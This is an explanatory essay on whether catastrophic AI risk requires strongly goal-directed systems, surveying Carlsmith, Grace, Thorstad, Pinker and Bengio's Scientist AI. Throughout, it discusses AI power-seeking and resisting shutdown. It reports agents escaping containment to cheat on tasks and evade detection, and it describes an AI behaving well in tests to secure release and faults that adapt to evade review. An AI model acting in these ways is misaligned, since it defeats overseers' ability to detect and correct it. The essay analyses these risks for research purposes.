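# Whether catastrophic AI risk depends on strongly goal-directed systems

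## The agency premise and the ways in which an AI system can be weakly agentic

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI systems will cause human extinction or permanently end humanity's control over its own future. In the scenario that philosophers and AI researchers discuss most, an AI system has a goal of its own that conflicts with human interests. The system is more capable than the people around it, and it gains enough power to achieve the goal whether or not they object.

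This account depends on the agency premise, the assumption that advanced AI systems will be strongly goal-directed. A system is strongly goal-directed if it seeks an outcome by planning, in many contexts and over long periods, and takes new opportunities to bring that outcome about. The premise could be false even if AI becomes extremely capable. Some AI is tool-like, meaning that it answers or carries out a user's requests and holds no objective between them. Many possible systems lie between a tool and a single-minded planner, and an argument about the planner may not apply to them.

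### The standard argument

A short version of the argument appears in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, a 2024 list from a research group that studies the prospects of advanced AI. Together with the usual explanation of why an AI system would seek power, it comes to four steps:

1. People will build highly capable AI systems that have goals and pursue them autonomously.
2. Most of the goals that such systems might have conflict with human welfare, and developers will not find a reliable way to give them the exceptions.
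3. Almost any goal gives a system reason to gain resources and influence and to avoid shutdown, so these systems will seek power.
4. Because they are more competent than people, they will get it, and humanity will lose control of its future.

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith stated the reasoning more carefully in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which sets out six premises and assigns a probability to each. The premises are that (1) by 2070, it will be possible to build AI systems that are powerful and agentic in the relevant way; (2) there will be strong incentives to build them; (3) it will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy; (4) some deployed systems will seek power with very large effects; (5) this will grow into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity;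 and (6) that disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

The argument needs an agency premise from the start, because a system without goals has none that could conflict with ours. Sources differ, however, in how much agency they require. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, lists goal-directedness as a precondition of the argument, meaning that some systems pursue goals consistently over long periods. AI Impacts' fuller statement of the case, *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents*, requires only that some systems systematically choose actions that make certain states of the world more likely, and it counts humans as such systems, inconsistent as they are. A reader can therefore accept this looser premise without accepting Hadshar's stricter one.

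The claim that AI goals will conflict with human goals depends mostly on the strict version. Katja Grace, that fuller statement's main author, also wrote one of the most detailed critiques of the argument, *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). In it, she imagines one person who wants all things to be red and another who wants all things to be cubes. Both could get what they want, because everything could be a red cube, but they would compete for energy if each project might fail for lack of it. The conflict arises because each goal covers all things. A machine whose objective is to paint whatever passes along one conveyor belt red would not compete with anyone for the world's energy supply.

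Loss of control depends on the premise less directly. Carlsmith contrasts a power-seeking AI system with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not try to avoid being cleaned up. An opponent that plans around human countermeasures has to be goal-directed. But AI systems could also gain power without seeking it. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, point out that people might hand significant power to capable systems because they do useful work, and give the example of armies letting AI control their drones.

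### Instrumental convergence

The step from having a goal to seeking power rests on the thesis of instrumental convergence, according to which very different goals give an agent reason to seek the same means. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its best-known statement in 2012, drawing on earlier work by Steve Omohundro. His list of such means includes survival, keeping one's present goals unchanged, greater cognitive ability, better technology and more resources. Bales and colleagues give the example of an AI system whose only goal is to prove mathematical theorems. It would have reason to seek money, which could pay for research assistants and for computers to search through possible proofs. A few goals, such as doing nothing, are exceptions, so Bostrom claims only that the thesis holds for a wide range of goals.

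Carlsmith describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI players at hide and seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders were rewarded for staying out of sight and the seekers for seeing them, and neither team was rewarded for touching the objects. Both teams still learned to take control of the blocks and ramps, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps away before the seekers could reach them. Carlsmith notes that it is unclear how much planning the players did, and that the trainers were not trying to discourage this behaviour. The experiment is good evidence that resources are useful for unrelated objectives. It is weaker evidence about planning agents, because training could have reinforced grabbing ramps without producing any reasoning about what ramps are for.

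The most recent critique of the thesis, Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), separates three claims: that power would help with a wide range of goals, that a wide range of intelligent agents will therefore pursue power, and that they will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. The argument for existential risk depends on the third claim, but many statements of instrumental convergence establish only the first. Thorstad gives the example that money would serve many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. Carlsmith had anticipated a version of this objection, writing that most people do not devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. How much power someone seeks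 depends partly on how easily they can get it, and a very capable AI system might get it easily.

That exchange is about what else an agent values. It does not challenge the agency premise, but it shows that a strongly goal-directed system would not automatically be dangerous. Weak agency blocks the inference at a different step, because power might be useful for the outcome a system tends to produce without anything in the system connecting the two. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI system that runs an electrical grid and, because of a flaw in its objectives, sends electricity to only one of two towns during certain storms. People in the other town may suffer badly, but the system does not break into other computers to improve its calculations or resist when engineers take it offline.

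### Carlsmith's three properties

Carlsmith defines three properties to identify the systems for which the inference should work. A system has *advanced capability* if it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion, or military and political strategy. It does *agentic planning* if it uses models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. It has *strategic awareness* if these models represent with reasonable accuracy the effects of gaining or keeping power over people and the environment. Such a system could judge about as well as a human what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off, and it would use those judgements in its plans.

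A system can have some of these properties without the others. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, plans in Carlsmith's sense, but it lacks strategic awareness because it models only the board. A language model can write an excellent business plan without doing any agentic planning, if it does not choose its words in order to make the business succeed. Carlsmith's 2025 essay *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* also treats the ability to plan and behaviour driven by planning as separate conditions.

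The definition of agentic planning is also permissive. Carlsmith does not assume that the system maximizes anything, keeps the same objectives across circumstances, or always plans. A system that plans only after someone gives it a task still qualifies. Carlsmith models the definition on humans, who sometimes act without a plan, as when they pull a hand off a hot stove. So a patchily agentic system, strongly goal-directed in some contexts or periods and not in others, can have all three properties.

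The argument has to support the prediction that if a system would be planning toward a bad objective in some situation, and its model of the world allows it to recognise that power would help, it will by default seek power there. Carlsmith acknowledges that this prediction may not follow if the notion of planning is too permissive. He names sliding between weak and strong versions of the concept as one of the most likely ways for the whole argument to mislead.

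### Utility maximizers, pseudo-agents and weak pseudo-agents

Grace's critique starts from the same worry and names different versions of agency. At one extreme, a *utility maximizer* has a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome, and always takes the action with the highest expected number, given its beliefs. It has a reason to control anything that gives it leverage over the outcome, which for many utility functions means nearly everything. No physical system can do this calculation in full because there are too many actions and outcomes to consider, so Grace calls every real thing that pushes toward a goal, including people, a *pseudo-agent*.

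Pseudo-agents vary enormously, and Grace illustrates the range with a series of thermostats. An ordinary thermostat switches the heating on and off. A better one has a cleverer algorithm for adjusting the heat, and a still better one also controls the windows. A system far along the series takes every well-priced opportunity it can find to keep the room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit, including by upgrading the house, buying research and development, influencing the surrounding culture and building a mining empire. All of these devices have the same objective in a loose sense, but only the last kind would worry people outside the house.

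*Weak pseudo-agents* are toward the harmless end of the range. They make some outcome much more likely, but they don't search for novel ways to produce it or modify themselves to pursue it more consistently. Grace's example is a machine that tidies a house by following a huge number of if-then rules, such as moving north if its body is in the hallway. With enough well-chosen rules, the house gets tidy every day, but the machine does not search for ways to make it tidy. If the owner leaves a wardrobe across the hallway and no rule covers wardrobes, the machine will not go round through the garden. There is also no pressure on it to become a more coherent agent, unless the designer happened to include rules that lead it to alter itself.

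Broadly, a weakly agentic system tends to bring about an outcome in familiar settings but does not reliably defend the outcome or look for new ways to reach it. AI Impacts gives the horse as an example. Horses have inclinations and act on them, but they do not zealously pursue any one state of the world, and a horse that did would probably be worth less to its owner.

The tidying machine may run on if-then rules, but that does not settle whether it plans. Carlsmith observes that all complex thought consists of many simple steps, so a large enough set of rules could add up to a planner. The relevant evidence is how the machine behaves when the wardrobe is in the way.

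### Three respects in which agency can be weak

Grace doubts that a single scale from thermostat to maximizer is enough to describe agency, and published attempts to rate AI systems use several dimensions. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) scores systems separately on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. AlphaGo gets an intermediate score for autonomy and a low one for generality, because it works only in Go. ChatGPT-3.5, a chatbot from OpenAI, gets a relatively high score for generality, a difference that a single overall ranking would hide.

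For the agency premise, three dimensions matter most. One is how hard a system searches for plans within an episode, meaning one bounded run on one task, after which the system's working state disappears unless something stores it. Another is whether it has a persistent goal, an objective that carries over from one episode to the next. The last is whether it shows the same goal in different contexts. Carlsmith's 2025 essay gives reasons to care about each. Dangerous power-seeking requires that planning drive the system's behaviour in the particular case at hand, and that its later behaviour be coherent enough to finish the plan instead of abandoning it for other priorities. It also requires a time horizon long enough for power to be worth having. A system with ten minutes to finish a coding task may have no time to break into extra computers, even if they would help. (Horizon and persistence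 are not quite the same thing, since a system could aim at a distant outcome during a single short run.)

The following placements of five familiar systems are rough, and a different product or a different person could sit elsewhere.

| System | Search within an episode | Goal persists between episodes | Same goal in different contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Very hard, but only over moves | No | No, the goal exists only in chess |
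| Chatbot | Slight to considerable, depending on the request | Not unless software stores it | Little, since each user brings a new task |
| Coding agent | Hard, over many steps | As far as saved notes and files allow | Little, since the task comes from the user |
| Company | Moderate and slow, with many planners | Yes, often for decades | Largely, with internal conflicts |
| Person | Moderate, with much habit and reflex | Yes for some goals, with lapses | Partly |

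The chess engine shows why the columns need to be separate. Within a game, it may search further ahead than any human, and it plays every game to win. But nothing it does in one game serves the next; for example, it does not lose on purpose to mislead an opponent in a later game. It has the same objective each time because that objective is built into the program.

How agentic a chatbot or coding agent is depends heavily on its scaffolding, the software that gives the model memory, tools and repeated calls. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) attributes an agent's autonomy to how it is configured rather than to the tools it can reach. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code can take many actions from a single prompt. *AI Agentic Programming* (2025), a survey of such systems, describes how they change course after compiler errors and failed tests, and finds that they behave more like classical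 agents when developers add memory and planning routines. These systems already do much more than a weak pseudo-agent. Research agents with layers of memory can also keep a long project going, so a developer can make a system more persistent without changing the underlying model.

For a company or a person, an episode is less clearly defined, and might be a project or a working day. A company's search for new opportunities can be slow and clumsy, but its accounts, contracts and job descriptions keep its objectives stable as staff change. AI Impacts lists companies as a difficulty for the standard argument, because the argument seems to apply to them too, yet they have not destroyed humanity. Carlsmith answers that human abilities limit companies and human values guide them, and that neither would be true of a company made entirely of AI. People are uneven in every column. The same person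 can plan a trip across a continent in detail, give up on a resolution to go to the gym every day after a week, and be ruthless in business but generous at home.

### Weak on average and never strong

Agency varies within a system as well as between systems, so "AI is weakly agentic" can mean two things. It may mean that a system's goal-directedness is weak on average over the situations it meets, or that it is never strong in any of them. The second claim implies the first but not vice versa, because a system that is weakly goal-directed on average can still be strongly goal-directed in some situations.

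Two systems can pursue an unintended objective equally often on average but differ greatly in how likely they are to achieve it. Suppose that each system works through 1,000 tasks, that every task offers ten successive openings for advancing the objective, and that the plan succeeds only if the system takes all ten. The steady system takes each opening independently with a probability of 5 percent. The patchy system takes none on 950 of the tasks and all of them on the other 50. Each takes 5 percent of its openings on average, so an evaluator who measured only that average could not tell them apart. Yet the steady system's chance of completing the plan on a given task is 0.05 to the tenth power, or about one in ten trillion, while the patchy system completes it on 50 tasks.

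Real openings are not independent of one another, and the exact figures are meaningless. But a plan with many steps is still more likely to be finished if effort is concentrated, so the average is a poor guide to whether anything will get finished. Similarly, Carlsmith's premises require that some deployed systems encounter *some* inputs on which they seek power, and an average over all inputs cannot rule that out.

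But the patchy system can complete only plans that fit inside one episode if its 50 strong episodes are scattered and nothing carries over between them. A plan that takes months would also need a persistent goal, or a person or software to join the episodes together.

### Catastrophe and existential catastrophe

How much agency a disaster requires also depends on the kind of disaster. A catastrophe is civilization-scale harm from which recovery may still be possible. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Not all writers on AI distinguish the two in this way. Bales and colleagues use "catastrophic risk" for both globally devastating harm and threats to human existence, autonomy or potential. Carlsmith follows the philosopher Toby Ord, who defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

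Existential catastrophes differ from other catastrophes in more than size. If a failure of automated power grids killed hundreds of millions of people but the survivors could rebuild, it would be a catastrophe but not an existential one. If AI systems took over every important decision without killing anyone, and people could never regain control, that would be existential on the definition above. Some philosophers would dispute the label in the second case because the systems in charge might create a good future. Carlsmith allows that sharing power with AI could turn out to be right, provided that humanity chooses it knowingly rather than having it imposed.

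Carlsmith's six-premise argument counts power-seeking as high-impact if it causes more than a trillion dollars of damage, and uses a further premise to get from there to permanent disempowerment. A short burst of strong planning, or a weakly agentic system in charge of something important, might cause that much damage. Permanent disempowerment is harder to explain without a system that keeps defending its gains, because people would otherwise have time to notice the damage and stop it.

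## The argument that without strong agency the existential risk is negligible

If permanent disempowerment requires a system that keeps defending its gains, then weakly agentic AI may seem to pose almost no existential risk. Written out, the argument has three premises:

1. An existential catastrophe needs something that keeps pushing toward it against human attempts to stop it.
2. Among AI-related causes, only strongly goal-directed AI does that.
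3. Advanced AI will be weakly agentic, or people can keep it that way.

The conclusion is that the existential risk from AI is negligible.

The intuition behind premise 1 is Carlsmith's contrast between a power-seeking AI system and nuclear contamination, which does not resist the people cleaning it up. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) partly support premise 2. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, they divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, meaning the ability to act on the world, and hold that "all three pillars are required to be present for dangerous agency". But that claim is about dangerous agents, and they treat human misuse of a non-agentic system as a separate danger.

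Premise 3 is the most contested. Grace gives reasons to think that advanced AI might turn out weakly agentic without anyone insisting on it. Bengio thinks that developers could build powerful non-agentic AI but are mostly building agentic AI instead. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which states the views of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejects the premise on the grounds that artificial superintelligence is "very likely to exhibit goal-oriented behavior".

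### Two pictures of a world of weak agents

Grace follows each of her counterarguments with a sketch of how the world might look if it were correct, and two of the sketches concern weak agency. In one, AI systems are everywhere and have all sorts of goals, but they "rarely do anything shocking or galaxy-brained". Some trade shares, some direct traffic, and some try to win an election for the Democratic Party or make Walmart as profitable as possible. The Walmart system plans strategically and forecasts business conditions, but it does not build nanotechnology to manipulate everyone's brains, because its designers made it behave like someone trying to make Walmart profitable, and such a person would not do that.

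In the other scenario, few AI systems pursue goals. Customers mostly want programs like GPT or the image generator DALL-E, which turn an input into an output without trying to change anything in the world. Companies that want to build non-agentic systems can do so easily, and training never produces an agent unexpectedly. Some systems match or exceed humans in agency, but they do little of the economy's work.

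Grace's case for these pictures is partly economic. Goal-directed systems are valuable because they can work out strategies that people would otherwise have to devise. But if a relentless optimizer does terrible damage when its goal is slightly wrong, it should also cause many smaller unpleasant surprises, which buyers would notice. Employers often prefer staff who follow rules predictably to staff who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways. Grace expects the market to settle on more agency than is good for society, because some of the side effects will fall on people other than the buyers, but sees no reason to expect a very high degree of it.

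She also doubts that weak agents would inevitably turn themselves into strong ones. Some theorists argue that an agent with inconsistent preferences has a reason to repair them, and so will come to resemble a utility maximizer. Grace imagines an entity that prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that something is wrong with its view of oranges and decides to value them the same as pears, but its preferences are still circular. Grace suspects that most repairs would do better than this one, but an agent under pressure to become coherent will not necessarily become so.

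The second picture looks less plausible now than when she published it in August 2022. By 2025, Bengio and colleagues reported that the leading AI companies were concentrating on agents able to plan and act across almost every kind of task. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, from September 2026, describes recent incidents in which agents escaped containment to cheat on assigned tasks, tried to evade detection, and coordinated toward goals that nobody had specified. He attributes this to ordinary training, in which a model first learns to imitate text by people who were pursuing goals, and reinforcement learning then makes whatever succeeds at a task more likely. After training, the system behaves as if it were still being rewarded.

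These incidents count less against the first picture. An agent that breaks rules to finish its task may still have no interest in the world beyond that task. But it has certainly done something shocking, whereas Grace's Walmart system was supposed to behave only in ways its designers had in mind. Grace claims only to have found gaps in the standard argument, and she calls those gaps "not necessarily unfillable".

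### Doubts about the step from goals to power

Some sceptics accept, at least for the sake of argument, that AI systems will have goals. Thorstad, for example, disputes instead the inference from having goals to seeking catastrophic amounts of power. He considers an informal argument for the inference and then a mathematical one.

The informal argument is that developers will accidentally give AI systems the wrong goals. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a system that has to cure cancer as fast as possible and induces tumours in every living person to run more trials. Thorstad replies that some misalignment is likely, but the argument requires an extreme form of it. A system that slightly overvalued situations in which people drink green tea would also be misaligned. To threaten humanity, a system would have to give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or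 so much weight to something else that this harm hardly counted. Thorstad put Russell's scenario to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which refused to infect anyone and gave sensible moral reasons. Its response is good evidence that it understands the objection to the plan, but weaker evidence of how it would act, since an agent that cheats on a task may also be able to explain why cheating is wrong.

The mathematical argument is a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. It models an agent that moves between states, each with its own reward, and compares how many options different moves leave open. For example, an agent might be able either to shut down, which leaves it in one state permanently, or to carry on and settle in any of nine others. Across all the ways of assigning ten different rewards to these ten states, shutdown gets the highest reward in only a tenth. A patient agent, which cares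 mainly about where it ends up, will therefore avoid shutdown in the other nine tenths. Turner and colleagues prove a more general version of this result, and conjecture that such agents would also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

Thorstad answers that keeping one's options open does not amount to disempowering humanity, because an agent might want the options in order to save the whales. He also shows that the reasoning gives an odd result when the shutdown state is replaced with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can enter but never leave, where it does things like count sheep. If Dreamland has 90 states, then in the example above it contains the highest reward in 90 of every 99 orderings, so most agents should go there and stay. If that prediction is right, developers have an easy way to make agents harmless. If it is wrong, because a sophisticated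 agent would see little difference between 90 ways of counting sheep, then counting states is a poor way to predict behaviour, and the original result about shutdown is much less convincing.

Thorstad's last objection is to the shuffling itself. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and swapping those two values on paper does not show that he could easily have grown up to be a robber. Training does not assign goals at random either, so the number of dangerous reward orderings is weak evidence of how often developers will produce a dangerous system. This seems right. The dispute then becomes an empirical one about what training produces, and Bengio's incidents are a reason not to be complacent about that.

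In an earlier working paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) adds what he calls the wise fool problem. The theorems concern agents clever enough to overpower humanity, but they model these agents with simple forms of reward learning that cannot capture even human thought. In *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, Arepo (2026) goes further and suspects that nobody can repair the definition of instrumental convergence, while disclaiming expertise in the field.

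Thorstad's own conclusion is narrower. He argues that "these leading arguments do not establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit", his name for the strong form of instrumental convergence that the case for existential risk depends on. Showing that these arguments fail does not show that AI is safe. It also does not support premise 3, because if Thorstad is right, strongly goal-directed AI is less dangerous than many people believe, and whether AI will be strongly goal-directed matters less.

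### Pinker and LeCun

The psychologist Steven Pinker is more dismissive, for a different reason. In a statement reposted in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, he attributes takeover scenarios to "the fallacy that intelligence implies a will to power". The introduction to Pinker's *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* quotes him as tracing megalomania to the natural selection of one species of primate. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has also long argued that the drive to dominate comes from evolution, not intelligence. But LeCun wants to build systems that plan toward objectives within built-in guardrails, so his optimism does not depend on weak agency.

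The argument from instrumental convergence does not assume that AI inherits a will to power, so pointing out that AI did not evolve does not rebut it. Pinker's other point bears more directly on premise 3. He says that a system that pursued one goal while ignoring all others would be "artificially stupid", and that no technologically sophisticated society would build one and put it in charge. That may be true of a system whose single-mindedness is obvious, but it is less reassuring if training can produce goals that developers did not choose and have trouble detecting.

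Pinker returned to the subject in autumn 2026, after the blogger Scott Alexander challenged him to a public debate. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined the debate but stood by his claim that "most of the doomer scenarios are preposterous", beginning with the AI that turns human bodies into paperclips. In November, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) criticized *AI 2027*, a forecast Alexander co-wrote. In one of its endings, a superintelligent AI waits until people trust it and then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Pinker reports that Alexander puts the chance of human extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three.

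Pinker calls particular doom scenarios "preposterous", which is close to "negligible" and further than any other sceptic here goes. But someone could find every detailed scenario absurd and still assign some probability to ones nobody has thought of. The open letter also appeared under a subheading describing the dangers of AI as real.

### Scientist AI

Premise 3 allows that people might deliberately keep AI weakly agentic. The most developed plan for this is Scientist AI, a design by Bengio and colleagues for a system meant to predict and explain without pursuing goals. They observe that someone with locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent but unable to act on the world, so intelligence can exist without the rest of agency. In their design, they keep the intelligence, restrict the system's actions to reporting probabilities, and try to eliminate goal-directedness.

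On this approach, having a goal means preferring some outcomes to others and choosing outputs for their effects. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) call the alternative "disinterested", meaning that the system has no preference among the outcomes its predictions could cause. Such a system can still understand agents, and might correctly predict that a fraudster will lie while having no reason to lie itself.

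#### How the Predictor learns

An ordinary language model learns to continue human text, and may absorb the writers' aims together with their facts. Before Scientist AI is trained, software would turn most texts into records of who claimed what. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company that states on a particular date that its product is safe. The training data would record only that the company said so, and the system would have to work out separately whether the product is safe. Only measurements, proofs, computed results and hypotheses whose truth is still in question would appear as plain factual statements.

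A neural network called the Predictor then learns to estimate the Bayesian posterior of any given statement, which is its probability given a starting assumption and all the evidence. A second component, the Explainer, generates intermediate statements that might help, as a proof sketch can raise a mathematician's confidence in a theorem. The Predictor scores these statements too, so people can inspect the steps behind an answer.

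The central rule, *consequence-invariance*, is that nothing in the training process may reward, penalise or select a Predictor because of what happens when people use its answers. This excludes reinforcement learning from real-world results, which is how Bengio thinks many current systems become goal-seeking. It even forbids developers from comparing saved versions of the network by how accurate their forecasts proved after release. A Predictor selected this way might learn to make the world more predictable.

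Bengio and colleagues expect extra computing power to make such a system safer, because it would bring the Predictor closer to the one correct answer. They propose using the system to speed up science, help with research on building smarter AI safely, and check the actions of other AI systems. For example, if an agent proposed installing a software patch, the Predictor would estimate the probability that installing it would cause specified harms, and a guardrail would block the patch if that risk was too far above the risk of doing nothing. Any agency the overall system needs would be in scaffolding that people can read and audit.

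#### The safety bound

Even under these rules, training could produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. The 2026 paper contains a bound on how likely that is:

*probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R*

The proof groups all possible Predictors by how well they score on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

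Those numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because a serious catastrophe would require the Predictor to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, which random error is very unlikely to produce. They argue that C is modest because training never rewards harmful consequences. Even if a goal-seeking process formed inside the network, they argue, it would still have to produce the same rare pattern of coordinated errors, but they concede that a network might contain beliefs that never appear in its stated explanations. The inequality is simple, so the safety case depends almost entirely on the estimates of R and C.

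#### What the design leaves open

The bound covers only harm that arises from goals hidden in the Predictor. It excludes harm from unintended errors, deliberate misuse, agents that developers build on top of the Predictor, and interactions between several Predictors. It also takes the evidence as given, so if the data contain no sign of a hazard, even an honest Predictor will miss it.

Misuse is the largest of these gaps. Bengio and colleagues note that a user could ask a Scientist AI how to design a bioweapon or tailor propaganda for an election. A user could also turn it into an agent by asking what to do next to achieve a goal, doing it, reporting the result and asking again. Bengio and colleagues rely on technical guardrails, security and law to prevent such misuse.

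A subtler difficulty is that predictions can change what they predict. If a trusted system forecasts a bank run, customers may rush to withdraw their money, but if it forecasts calm, they may leave their money where it is. Either forecast could then come true, so something has to choose between them. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) places this choice in the scaffolding of Scientist AI, not in the Predictor. The choice can then at least be inspected, but whoever writes the scaffolding has some influence over which future occurs.

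Researchers were still building Scientist AI in November 2026, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, which also reports that Bengio launched LawZero, the non-profit behind it, in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists. LawZero has since received 300 million Canadian dollars from the governments of Canada and Germany, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). The 2026 paper lists requirements for the software that would rewrite the training data but does not provide an algorithm. Scientist AI therefore supports the claim that people might be able to keep advanced AI non-agentic, but it does not yet show that they can, or that companies selling agents would want to.

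### From "lower" to "negligible"

The argument is valid if we read all three premises as having no exceptions, and premise 3 as meaning that AI *will* be weakly agentic. But each premise is much more plausible if it allows exceptions, and then the conclusion doesn't follow.

Premise 3 has to cover every sufficiently capable system, because one strong agent might be enough to cause an existential catastrophe. The premise would be false in Grace's second picture, in which a few systems are at least as agentic as humans. It would also be false if a system were weakly goal-directed on average but strongly goal-directed on some tasks. Even if people can keep AI weakly agentic, the risk depends on whether they do.

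Premise 2 leaves out humans, who are goal-directed. A government or a terrorist group can keep pursuing an outcome with the help of AI that has no goals, and so can an organisation in which people and software share the planning. As for premise 1, an asteroid could cause human extinction without resisting anyone. A sufficiently lethal engineered pathogen might need only one release, and people might not try to stop a gradual transfer of decisions to machines until it was too late. Premise 1 is most convincing for harms that unfold slowly enough for people to notice and correct them.

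Even modest doubts about each premise add up. Someone who is 90 percent confident in each of the three premises, and treats them as independent, would put the chance that all three are true at about 73 percent. If the existential risk is 10 percent when any premise is false and zero otherwise, the total risk is about 2.7 percent, which few people would call negligible for human extinction. To get the total below one in a thousand, this person would need to be about 99.7 percent sure of each premise.

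The premises do support a weaker conclusion. If advanced AI is only weakly agentic, an important route to catastrophe becomes less likely, and more of the remaining risk comes from people and institutions than it otherwise would, with less from a machine that outwits them. Most of these writers claim little more than this. Grace identifies gaps, Thorstad rejects particular arguments, and Bengio's group hopes to eliminate accidental loss of control while leaving misuse to other safeguards.

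### A case for concern that does not depend on agency

*AI Risk for Epistemic Minimalists*, a 2021 essay by Alex Flint, tries to justify concern about AI without assuming that it will have goals. Flint observes that every powerful system so far has humans among its parts. A court cannot issue a summons if all its staff stay at home, and Google's search engine would eventually fail without people to maintain its software and power supply. A Mars rover can do a few things alone, but it influences the future only through the people who use its data. AI may soon allow people to build systems that have power over the future without needing human parts.

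People are good at improving things they can tinker with, such as aeroplanes and plumbing. They have never been able to tinker with human minds, so every powerful system has had a part they could not steadily improve. Once that limit disappears, Flint expects human power to grow greatly and quickly, over years or decades. He expects this growth to come first, whether humans later lose that power to a single machine or a web of automated services, or keep it for ever.

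Flint then argues from history that another rapid increase in humanity's power should, by default, raise existential risk. Humans have become far more powerful over the past few thousand years, and existential risk has grown as a result, even leaving AI aside. He compares humanity to a teenager who suddenly acquires vast wealth and the ability to remake the physical world. This might go well if the teenager gained these powers slowly or had wise help, but Flint sees no sign of such restraint, since companies seem to release AI about as fast as ordinary economic incentives would lead them to.

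This argument directly challenges premise 2, and it would survive even if premise 3 were certainly true, because the goals in it belong to humans. The evidence for it is thin, though. Human history is a single long trend, and much of the increase in risk comes from a few technologies designed to destroy, such as nuclear weapons. Most gains in human power, from irrigation to antibiotics, did not threaten civilization, and some could reduce natural risks like asteroid impacts. Flint acknowledges that power can grow safely and claims only to describe the default. He also gives no mechanism by which AI would cause a catastrophe and no estimate of how likely one is. His argument is a good reason not to treat the risk as zero before looking at the details, but it doesn't establish whether the risk is one in ten or one in ten thousand.

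### Evidence that would bear on each premise

The most useful evidence on premise 1 would come from harmful technologies and practices that nothing was actively defending. If societies have usually withdrawn them in time, that supports the premise. If societies have often failed to, because the damage was invisible or too many people profited, then a catastrophe may not require anything that actively resists correction. Studies of how fast an engineered pandemic could spread also matter, because correction is useless if the decisive damage comes first.

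Premise 2 would be hard to defend if experiments showed that tool-like AI gives ordinary people most of the help they would need to build weapons of mass destruction. Evidence that simple software can turn a non-agentic predictor into a competent long-term planner would also undermine it. If tool-like AI added little to what a determined group could already do, strongly goal-directed AI would account for a larger share of the danger.

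Premise 3 is the easiest to test. Researchers can measure whether systems keep the same unintended goal across tasks, whether they look for new ways to reach it and resist correction, and whether these tendencies grow with capability. Researchers could also train many small Predictors under Bengio's rules and count how many underestimate harm in a coordinated way, to get a first estimate of the quantities in the safety bound. If a working Scientist AI matched agents on valuable tasks, customers' choices between the two would show whether there is demand for an AI without goals.

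## Whether failures without persistent goals can be corrected

Premise 1 holds that an existential catastrophe needs something that keeps pushing toward it despite human attempts to stop it. Its best support is Carlsmith's contrast between power-seeking AI and passive harm, such as a nuclear accident. A system that is not seeking power can do only as much accidental harm as its existing power allows, and it will not fight to keep that power. Carlsmith finds it much harder to see how people would fail to notice and contain such a failure before it reached an existential scale.

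A system that works against its own correction can also distort the evidence about whether it needs correcting. Unlike a bridge or a rocket, an AI system with a bad objective and a good understanding of its situation might behave well in tests so that its developers release it. The developers could then learn little from a clean test record.

### Passive and adaptive faults

Suppose a fault faces ten independent reviews, each with an even chance of catching it. The probability that it survives all ten is one half to the tenth power, or about 0.1 percent.

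Now suppose that the fault adapts, so that the chance of catching it halves after each review that misses it. The chances are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and the probability that the fault survives every review is

*1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × 15/16 × … ≈ 0.29*

If the reviewers catch the fault, they almost always do so in the first few attempts. If they have not caught it by the fifth review, they probably never will. A fault that adapts more slowly, so that the chances of catching it are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, is an intermediate case.

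| Number of reviews | Passive fault survives | Slowly adapting fault survives | Quickly adapting fault survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 33% | 38% |
| 5 | 3% | 17% | 30% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9% | 29% |
| 100 | Practically 0% | 1% | 29% |

Independent reviews will eventually catch a fault if their chances of success add up to an unlimited total. The sum of one half, one third, one quarter and so on grows without limit, though slowly, while the sum of one half, one quarter, one eighth and so on never exceeds one. If reviews continue indefinitely, a fault that adapts to evade them can therefore escape for good only if it reduces their chances of success quickly enough.

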